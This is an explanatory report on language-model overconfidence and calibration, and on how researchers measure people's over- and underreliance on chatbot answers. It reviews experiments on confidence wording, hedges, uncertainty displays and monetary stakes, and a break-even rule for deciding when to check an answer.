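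Anthropic's factual test subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model can improve its score by giving answers that are only 51% likely to be right. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models scored almost the same, but a user who would lose an hour to each wrong answer and spend only a couple of minutes looking up each question the model declined would be worse off with Mythos 5.1.

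This explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it gives its confidence as 98% instead of 80%. If a test counts only right and wrong answers, stated confidence doesn't affect the score. Developers who want stated confidence to match accuracy could use the Brier score in training, since a model gets its best expected score when its stated confidence equals its true probability of being right.

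Researchers have also begun to look inside models for the causes of overconfidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two models with three billion parameters factual questions and how confident they were in their answers. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and asked for its confidence again. In some cases, the model reported much less confidence in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. The researchers traced which parts of the network were responsible for this difference.

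A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Adjusting ten components also improved calibration. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 57 points to 2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

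Better calibration didn't always make confidence scores more useful. The adjustment that gave Llama its smallest calibration gap also gave it a slightly worse Brier score than a milder adjustment did (0.161 compared with 0.146), probably because Llama's confidence scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones as well.

Mazzaccara and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-4B. Certainty seemed to be the default, and the model hedged only when a small group of internal features became active. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 answers that wrongly expressed certainty in words. It also made the model say "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases in which it had wrongly committed to an answer, but changed only one of the 241 cases in which it had wrongly rated its confidence as 5. Training a model to hedge more may therefore do little to correct its numerical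 confidence ratings.

Both studies used small models, and the largest one Zhao and colleagues checked had seven billion parameters. The studies show that overconfidence can have a specific internal cause that researchers can change, but not that the same mechanism operates in leading chatbots.

### What error rate to attach to a confident answer

Overconfidence is common in language models, but it can no longer be assumed for every model and task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize earlier research as showing that models could express calibrated confidence as early as 2022 if researchers asked in the right way, but that most were overconfident, and that more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Newer results continue this trend unevenly. Some models from 2026 are close to calibrated on short questions or in their most confident answers about documents, while others from the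 same year still get about a fifth of their "98% sure" answers wrong.

The wording of a prompt also affects how closely a model's confidence follows its accuracy. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether pieces of writing were faithful to their sources. Some prompts warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both possible verdicts before choosing one. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average calibration error from 8.9 points to 3.8. Newer leading models kept their accuracy with these prompts, while older ones lost some. A reader could try the same approach, but Hsiao tested it on judging existing text, where confidence may be easier to calibrate than when a model answers from memory.

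A reader who sees "98% sure" therefore gets a better starting estimate of the chance of error from the model's error rate on that kind of task than from the implied 2%. In Sánchez's chart quiz, five of the six models were wrong 3% to 6% of the time. On the document questions with the whole collection, 20% to 33% of the models' answers were wrong.

High confidence should lower the estimated chance of error more for some models than for others. Qwen3.8-Max was wrong on 26% of the document questions, but on only 6.6% of those where it was at least 90% confident. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the error rate fell only from 21% to 19%, because it was at least that confident in almost every answer. An answer without caveats from a chatbot that seldom hedges should hardly change the estimate.

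For the reader with an hour at stake and a two-minute check that spoils 2% of right answers, the break-even error rate was 7.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's confident document answers had an error rate of 19%, far above break-even, so she should check them. Qwen3.8-Max's rate was 6.6%, just below break-even, but that figure comes from five errors in 76 answers. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so she can't yet be confident that skipping the check is better.

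## Judging an unchecked answer by its outcome or by the decision

Suppose the reader with an hour at stake knows from a long record that 3% of her chatbot's confident answers are wrong. A two-minute check that finds 80% of errors and never makes a correct answer wrong is worth doing only if the error rate is above 4.5%, so she leaves the next 100 confident answers unchecked. Did she rely on the chatbot too much?

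Most experimenters would count three cases of overreliance, one for each wrong answer she accepted. Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They propose "strategy-graded" reliance instead, which depends on whether accepting the answers was the best policy given what she could know. By that standard, she didn't overrely. She lost 180 minutes to the three missed errors. If she had checked everything, she would have spent 200 minutes on checks and 12 on repairs, and lost another 36 to errors she still missed, for a total of 248. Her overreliance count would have fallen from three to an average of 0.6, but she would have lost 68 more minutes.

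The decision standard can also be harsher. If 15% of the 100 answers were wrong and she still checked none, 15 skipped checks would count as overreliance by outcome, but all 100 would be mistakes by the decision standard, including the 85 where the answer happened to be right.

Researchers nearly always judge reliance by outcome. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about ten counted people as overrelying whenever they ended up with the AI's wrong answer, even if their answer before seeing the advice was also wrong. Another ten counted only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The other two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. All three methods require an answer key, which the person deciding didn't have.

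### How often to follow the AI, and when

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that outcome scoring leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong AI answers, which suggests they should have followed the advice less.

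Their framework separates how often someone follows the AI from in which cases she follows it. Suppose a reader and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Seventy questions are about history, and the chatbot is right on 80% of them. The other 30 are about her employer's rules, and the chatbot is right on only 20% of those.

Her *reliance level* is the share of these disagreements in which she goes with the chatbot. Guo and colleagues leave out cases where she and the chatbot agree, because nobody can tell in those cases whose answer she followed.

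The *rational baseline* is the best score she could get by following the same source every time. Always following the chatbot gives her 62 right answers and always following herself gives her 38, so the baseline is 62. The *rational benchmark* is the best score she could get by choosing case by case, using everything she can see. She would follow the chatbot on history and herself on her employer's rules, and get 80 right answers. Her reliance level would then be 70%, the appropriate level under their definition. The difference between benchmark and baseline, 18 answers, is the most she can gain by combining her own judgment with the chatbot's.

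Even this ideal reader accepts 14 wrong answers from the chatbot and rejects six right ones. Judged by outcome, these would be 14 cases of overreliance and six of underreliance, although she had no better policy available.

To explain a real person's losses, Guo and colleagues calculate the score she could have achieved by following the AI as often as she did, but in the best possible cases. Her *reliance loss* is the gap between that score and the benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Her *discrimination loss* is the gap between that score and her actual one, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. (Discrimination here means the person's ability to tell good advice from bad, while earlier it meant a property of the model's confidence.) They express both losses as shares of the possible gain, here 18 answers.

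| Reader | Follows the chatbot on history | Follows it on her employer's rules | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Follows too often | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 74 | 33% | 0% |
| Follows in the wrong cases | 55 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| Does both | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 68 | 33% | 33% |

The reader who follows the chatbot in the wrong cases has the appropriate level of reliance but does no better than someone who accepts every answer. She needs to know which questions the chatbot is bad at, so advising her to trust it more, or to trust it less, wouldn't help.

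Guo and colleagues measure both losses by points lost rather than by how far the reliance level is from the ideal. If the chatbot and the reader were equally good at every kind of question, every reliance level would give the same score, so it would make no sense to call any level a serious error.

The framework is about choosing between two answers, but the same accounting works for checks. The earlier chatbot marked 1,000 answers "95% sure" and was wrong on 2% of the general ones and 32% of the specialist ones. With an hour at stake on each answer, a reader who checks only the 100 specialist answers loses 1,792 minutes. A reader who checks 100 answers picked at random loses about 2,980 minutes, barely less than the 3,000 she would lose by checking nothing. Both readers check 100 answers, so counting checks would not reveal the difference between them.

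### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments, and in each case it changed what the results seemed to mean.

In one of them, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people overrely. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of raising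 or lowering their trust in general.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much better at this that someone who always accepted its answer would have outscored the participants in almost every condition. Even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by also using her own judgment. In such a task, the best policy includes accepting some wrong answers, so counting each one as overreliance mostly measures how often the AI is wrong. The reanalysis also helps explain why participants did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap explaining its prediction. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller among those told the accuracy.

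In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to following the AI at the right rate, without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

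The discrimination losses in these reanalyses may be too high. When each case has its own text or profile, the data contain only one true outcome for it, and the ideal decision maker in the main analysis effectively knows that outcome. No participant could have matched this benchmark, because it relies on the hindsight that the framework was supposed to remove. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, so that the ideal decision maker knew only how often the AI and the person were right within each group. They report that their conclusions held, but what a well-informed person could have achieved lies somewhere between the two estimates.

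### The dispute over complacency

Automation researchers had a similar argument about pilots and other operators who supervise machines. *Complacency* is their term for the habit of monitoring a machine too little, typically because it has been reliable. Experimenters have often measured it by whether operators missed a failure or noticed it late.

An operator's detection rate can mislead as a measure of how well she monitors. Suppose she has several other jobs, and the best use of her time is to glance at a gauge once every ten minutes. If a fault shows on the gauge for only two minutes, she will miss it 80% of the time even though she is monitoring as she should. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a passage from 2000 in which Moray and Inagaki object that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the system's design may be at fault.

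On their view, an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than she should, so researchers need to know how often she should check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) worked out the best monitoring pattern for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently, which seems to suggest complacency, but their monitoring improved over time. If the automation's reliability had led them to neglect it, we would expect their monitoring to become less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the pattern was inconsistent with complacency.

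In their model, the best monitoring pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the break-even rule, however, a check is worth less as errors become rarer. In both cases, a missed failure doesn't by itself show that someone should have checked more often.

Parasuraman and Manzey took up Moray and Inagaki's point in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which defines complacency as monitoring less often than some standard or optimal value. They still regard complacency as a real problem. It appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. The finding about practice is hard to reconcile with the improvement that Bagheri and Jamieson saw. The finding about competing tasks could support either side, since neglecting a monitor to do other work may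 be a good decision or a bad one.

Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper in which Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed dropping the word and asking instead whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In the terms used here, someone who skips a check may be wrong about the machine because she underestimated p, or she may be right about it and have a high break-even rate because she has little to lose.

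One of Aerossurance's cases shows how a good outcome can hide a bad decision. In May 2015, a team of British track workers near Doncaster had a near miss on a line open to trains. They had already walked back from the site that day without stopping the trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. Someone judging by outcome would call only the later walk complacent, although the team took much the same risk both times.

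Accident investigators mostly see the jobs that go wrong. Britain's rail investigators classed 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined from 2005 onwards under "complacency and over familiarity". To tell how much complacency adds to the risk, we would also need to know how often equally complacent teams finished work without an accident.

### Interventions that make people more cautious

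In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both overreliance and underreliance in a randomised trial with 400 people. Participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a deliberate mix of good and bad, and could change their answers.

One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a standard disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

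| What people saw | Accepted helpful advice | Accepted unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people accepted good and bad advice equally often. Highlighting words and withholding the answer both significantly reduced the acceptance of unhelpful advice, but neither significantly improved the ratio. Only the disclaimer did, and the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). None of the interventions improved the ratio on the jars. Withholding the final number cut the share of people who moved at all towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

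Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task, but people who had to work out the answer took longer. Withholding the answer reduced overreliance as measured by outcomes, but the extra time had no clear benefit for participants when all their gains and losses are counted.

The high share of bad advice also made caution look better than it would with a more accurate chatbot. Suppose a reader disagrees with a chatbot 100 times and its advice is helpful 90 of those times. If highlighting changed her behaviour as much as it did on the LSAT questions, she would reject about 13 more pieces of good advice and about two more pieces of bad advice. The fall in accepting helpful advice could be due to chance, and people might respond differently to a chatbot they knew to be good. Even so, an intervention that helps when half the advice is bad can easily do harm with a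 chatbot this accurate.

Bo and colleagues also counted a switch from one wrong LSAT answer to another as overreliance. They reason that people would have done better to rely on themselves and learn from the effort. But such a switch didn't reduce the participant's bonus, since neither answer earned one. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many switches to bad advice were probably of this kind. Under Guo and colleagues' accounting, these switches would not add to anyone's loss.

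Participants weren't allowed to consult other sources, so the trial tested whether they could recognise bad advice by reading it. They were poor at this, and on the LSAT questions their confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly.

### What the outcome standard gets right

The main advantage of counting accepted errors is that researchers need only a record of what people did and an answer key. To judge the decision, they would also have to estimate every term in the break-even rule and what the person could have known about the error rate. Measuring all of this for every participant would make studies slow and expensive, and the results would depend on many more assumptions.

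Scoring answers against a key still involves judgment, though. An experimenter using a simple key would have marked ChatGPT's "no" to Caldass as correct and recorded her reliance on it as appropriate, even though she got to the airport without an ESTA.

Outcome counts also measure harm. Three missed errors do the same damage whether or not it was sensible to risk them, and a company choosing between two chatbots has good reason to ask how many errors will end up in its finished work. But it should compare that number with the time its staff spend on checks. The reader at the start of this section could have caught most of the errors she missed, but checking would have taken her more time than she lost to them.

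A more serious objection is that the decision standard makes it too easy to excuse not checking. The break-even rate depends on the reader's own estimates of how much her time is worth and how much an error would matter, so someone who never checks anything can always say that her time is precious and that errors don't bother her.

If a user says that checking an answer takes too long, one reply is to compare that claim with how she spends her time elsewhere, at least when the loss would be her own. A traveller who spends 20 minutes comparing fares to save €15 values her time at no more than €45 an hour, which makes a two-minute check worth at most €1.50 of her time. If her trip costs €1,000 and there is a 5% chance that a wrong answer about entry rules will ruin it, a check that catches 80% of such errors is worth up to €40 to her, so she can't consistently say that two minutes is too long.

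A reader who underestimates the AI's error rate could also defend skipping a check as rational given her beliefs. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision maker couldn't use that defense, because she knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. Ordinary users can't be expected to know that much, but judging them only by their own beliefs is too lenient, because it would excuse anyone who had never thought about how often the AI is wrong.

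It is fairer to judge her by what she could have found out with reasonable effort. If she asks the chatbot about entry rules every week, and could have learned from five minutes' reading that it does badly on them, she was wrong to skip that reading. Someone who asks only once, about something trivial, is not wrong to skip it.

She can learn the error rate only from outcomes. A single wrong answer is weak evidence about whether she should have checked it, but a long run of answers can show whether her policy is sound. Three errors in 100 answers wouldn't justify skipping the checks, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and her threshold is 4.5%. Thirty errors in 1,000 would narrow the range to between about 2% and 4.3%, so she could then skip the checks with some confidence.

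## How confident wording changes what people check

People take an adviser's confidence as a sign of competence, a habit psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. A reader who opens fewer sources when a chatbot sounds sure is treating it as she would a colleague. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits the finding to Price and Stone (2004) and warns that the same habit could lead people to believe a chatbot that is confidently wrong. The habit saves time if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, because she can keep her checks for the hesitant ones. Otherwise, she skips checks on answers that are at least as likely to be wrong.

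### Why confidence is informative among people

Listeners can learn something from an adviser's confidence partly because a confident error damages the adviser's credibility more than a hesitant one. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) includes this in a model of how people keep track of their advisers. In the model, confident correct advice counts most in an adviser's favour, followed by unsure correct advice, then unsure wrong advice, and confident wrong advice counts most against the adviser. The exact weights hardly matter as long as they keep that order.

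Suppose an adviser earns 2 points for a right answer he sounds sure about and 1 for a right answer he sounds unsure about, and loses 1 point for an unsure wrong answer and 2 for a sure one. Two advisers each get seven questions out of ten right. The first sounds sure every time and scores 8. The second sounds sure about six of his right answers and unsure about the other four answers, and scores 10. The second adviser is no more accurate, but he gains credibility by showing which answers to doubt.

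The more a confident error would damage an adviser's reputation, the surer he has to be before it makes sense to sound confident, just as a penalty for wrong answers on a test discourages guessing. A listener who knows nothing about the subject can therefore learn more from hearing him say "I'm sure."

People don't apply such penalties very well. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) summarises research in which bad advisers quickly lost their reputation, but bad advice still shifted people's numerical estimates by about 10%. Joshua Zonca, quoted in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, gives the example of asking two acquaintances about an investment, one a show-off who is always sure of himself and the other cautious but often right. The research he is explaining found that people take too little account of such differences between advisers.

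A chatbot faces little of the penalty that a person would face for a confident error. A colleague who had told Caldass "no" would have heard about the missed flight, and so would others who might ask him for advice. ChatGPT would give the next traveller the same "no" in the same tone. Its developers could penalise confident errors in training, but the earlier evidence on overconfidence showed that training can also reward a confident tone.

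A reader can't penalize an assistant for wrong answers herself unless she finds out which ones were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback found an assistant with a good record more persuasive than one with a bad record, but the record made no significant difference among people who got no feedback.

When a person says she is sure, she may also mean that she has looked it up. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* took a chatbot's high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer. Other interviewees used confidence more cautiously, to decide which answers to look up themselves. Both kinds of reader would check confident answers less, but only the first would think the answers had already been checked.

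### What people believe about a confident answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its wording. Their 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

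The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The participants, who saw only the models' ordinary explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Most of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt therefore didn't reach the participants.

Wording strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be correct. Their estimates were lowest when the answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who uses length to decide what to check would check the short answers, but there is no sign here that short answers are more likely to be wrong.

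Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find the right one, so better wording helps readers most when they can check the answer.

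In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help raters spot wrong answers across seven models, but adding relevant outside information did. Most of the raters were AI models standing in for people, so the result is weaker evidence about how people respond to wording. A small human study tested whether the AI raters were a reasonable substitute.

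In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the advice's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one. The other five had medium confidence.

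Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with accurate confidence labels and by 2 points after advice with misleading ones. People followed wrong advice more readily when it was labeled "high", and they often rejected correct advice when it was labeled "low".

Fregosi and colleagues classed advice as "calibrated" or "miscalibrated" one answer at a time, according to whether the answer was right. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot makes some confident errors, and each of them would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 18-point difference therefore measures how much people rely on confidence labels and what they lose when a label misleads them, but not how much they would gain from a better calibrated chatbot.

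### Whether people actually check less

Steyvers and colleagues measured belief, and Fregosi and colleagues measured whether people took the advice, but neither measured whether people checked the answers. A reader can agree with an answer because she opened a source that confirmed it, or disagree without looking anything up, so a change in agreement doesn't show whether she checked more or less.

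Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recorded both in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which included links and were wrong on half the questions. For one of those groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

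| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Reported doing their own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 23% |
| No AI | – | 74% | 93% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The evidence on checking is more mixed, since the three AI groups didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked links or reported searching. But within the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

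The hedges couldn't have directed the extra searches toward wrong answers, because Kim and colleagues had added them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The participants couldn't have known that, and searching more after "I'm not sure" would be sensible with a speaker who hedges for a reason.

The hedges may have helped mainly as a general warning. People in the first-person group were right on about 76% of the questions with hedged answers and 74% of those without, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. If the hedges had worked only by showing people which answers to check, accuracy should have risen mostly on the questions with hedged answers. The comparison is rough, though, because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

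In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that people's agreement with an AI answer and their checking of it can change independently. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, and half of the answers were wrong. They recorded whether people clicked the links or used a search panel. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red.

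Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% without significantly changing how often people checked. Scoring each step didn't change agreement, but people checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. Measuring only agreement would not have shown this drop in checking.

Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the step-by-step scores drew people away from independent checking, but which answers people checked also matters. Among people who saw these scores, the odds of clicking a link or searching were about half as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The scores may therefore have helped people skip unnecessary checks, and accuracy was about the same in the two groups, at 65% and 66%.

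A less favourable explanation for the steady accuracy is that checks on these questions rarely caught an error, so people could skip many of them without getting more answers wrong. One participant described carefully verifying the answers by web search and being very confident in the results, but got only half of them right. People with step-by-step scores made fewer checks but didn't finish significantly faster.

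Some people rarely check answers, however they are worded. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), prior trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked a chatbot's answers, and those with more trust checked less. Knowing more about chatbots predicted more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, but not more checking. In the break-even rule, such knowledge seems to raise the catch rate s rather than the number of checks.

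### Relying on confident wording in four languages

Rathi and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. Bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair, saw hard geography questions with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". On average, they chose to rely on strongly worded replies 65% of the time, with rates of 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. They chose to rely even more often on replies with no expression of confidence, such as "The answer is", which supports treating a bare "no" as high stated confidence.

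People also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hear hedges all the time, so "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt, and discounting it is reasonable. Discounting it becomes a problem if the chatbot hedges because its answer is uncertain.

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded error by multiplying the reliance rates by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% of strongly worded answers in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They describe this as overreliance, but whether it is depends on how much a person would lose from an error as well as on the error rate. At a 15% error rate, the two-minute check breaks even at a loss of about 22 minutes, and few people would lose that much by getting the capital of Kiribati wrong. The reliance rates also came from choices in a questionnaire,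 and the error rates came from a different set of questions.

### When "I don't know" disappears

People have to notice that they don't know an answer before they can decide whether to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

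In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when nothing was at stake, people without AI answered about 27% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for people with it. In the experiment that also asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI.

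The advice was nearly always wrong, so its quality can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". Accuracy also fell, so some people must have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The design provides less evidence about whether following the advice was irrational. In the experiment where "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, a wrong answer had no worse consequences than declining to answer, so anyone who thought the AI might be right had nothing to lose by using its answer. Participants also could not have known that the researchers had picked questions on which it failed. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. Someone used to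 chatbots like these could reasonably have expected the AI to do better than her own 27%.

If the AI had been right on most questions, the same drop in "I don't know" answers might have raised accuracy. The experiments didn't test a reliable AI, so they can't show whether people would have deferred to one differently.

### Whether people respond to effort and stakes

Raising the stakes or making errors easier to find should reduce overreliance if people weigh the effort of checking against the possible loss, but should change little if they defer to AI out of habit. The earlier results from Vasconcelos and colleagues on bonuses and highlighted errors favour the view that people weigh effort against loss. Their other maze experiments examined the effort of checking in more detail.

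In one study, 340 people solved easy, medium or hard mazes with an AI's suggested exit. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. People accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path reduced this overreliance in hard mazes, but had no clear effect in easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that people can solve an easy maze about as quickly as they can follow the AI's path, while in a hard maze following the path is far easier than starting from scratch.

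In another experiment, some people got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no path. In a further experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money explanations were worth to 76 people. Explanations were worth more when they were easier to follow and when the maze was harder. The break-even rule predicts these results for a change in k, though the experiments inferred checking from whether people accepted wrong exits rather than observing it directly.

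In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Participants mentioned checking more for university essays and when a wrong answer would matter more. Some checked only when an answer looked strange, so they would miss an error that was fluently worded. People probably overstate how much they check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported basing their answers on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but clicked a link on only 31% to 35%.

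In three of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment and group | Declined, no stakes | Declined, 10 cents at stake | Right, no stakes | Right, 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
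| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often if they had the choice, and they got more questions right. The paid and unpaid groups received the same advice, so the improvement must have come from how people used it. It is therefore hard to attribute the unpaid results to blind deference, since part of what looked like misplaced trust was a lack of reason to care.

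Low stakes explain less than half of the effect, though. The payments closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI in Studies 3 and 4, and about a tenth in Study 2. Larger payments might have closed more of it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up, so the paid participants may have checked more or trusted their own memory instead.

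### Bad decisions and missing information

The payment rule lets us check whether people's choices fitted their own beliefs. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74%, so answering nearly every question made sense to them. But they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for those without AI. Their mistake was believing the AI, and the experiment gave them no feedback that could have corrected it.

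Oddly, people without AI departed more clearly from the payment rule. Their average confidence was 38%, yet they answered 79% of the questions. Even if they had no confidence at all in the questions they declined, their confidence in the ones they answered would average only 48%, so they must have answered some questions they thought they would probably get wrong. That was a poor decision by their own estimates, although they may have enjoyed guessing enough to justify losing a few cents.

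Supplying missing information and seeing what changes can show whether the lack of it, rather than bad judgment, caused a poor decision. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) did this with people trying to spot lies in game show transcripts. When they used a poor AI adviser without knowing how poor it was, they did worse than they would have done alone. When they learned its true accuracy, they recovered. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew how good it was. They could discount bad advice, and the loss came largely from expecting too much of an adviser whose record they couldn't see.

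Most of the errors in the film and puzzle experiments look similar. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, a person who followed a "high confidence" label to a wrong answer had no warning that the labels were misleading in seven cases out of 20. The researchers had even kept errors and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles so that people wouldn't become too distrustful. She overrelied if we judge by the outcome, but we would need evidence that she should have expected the label to mislead her before calling her decision a bad one.

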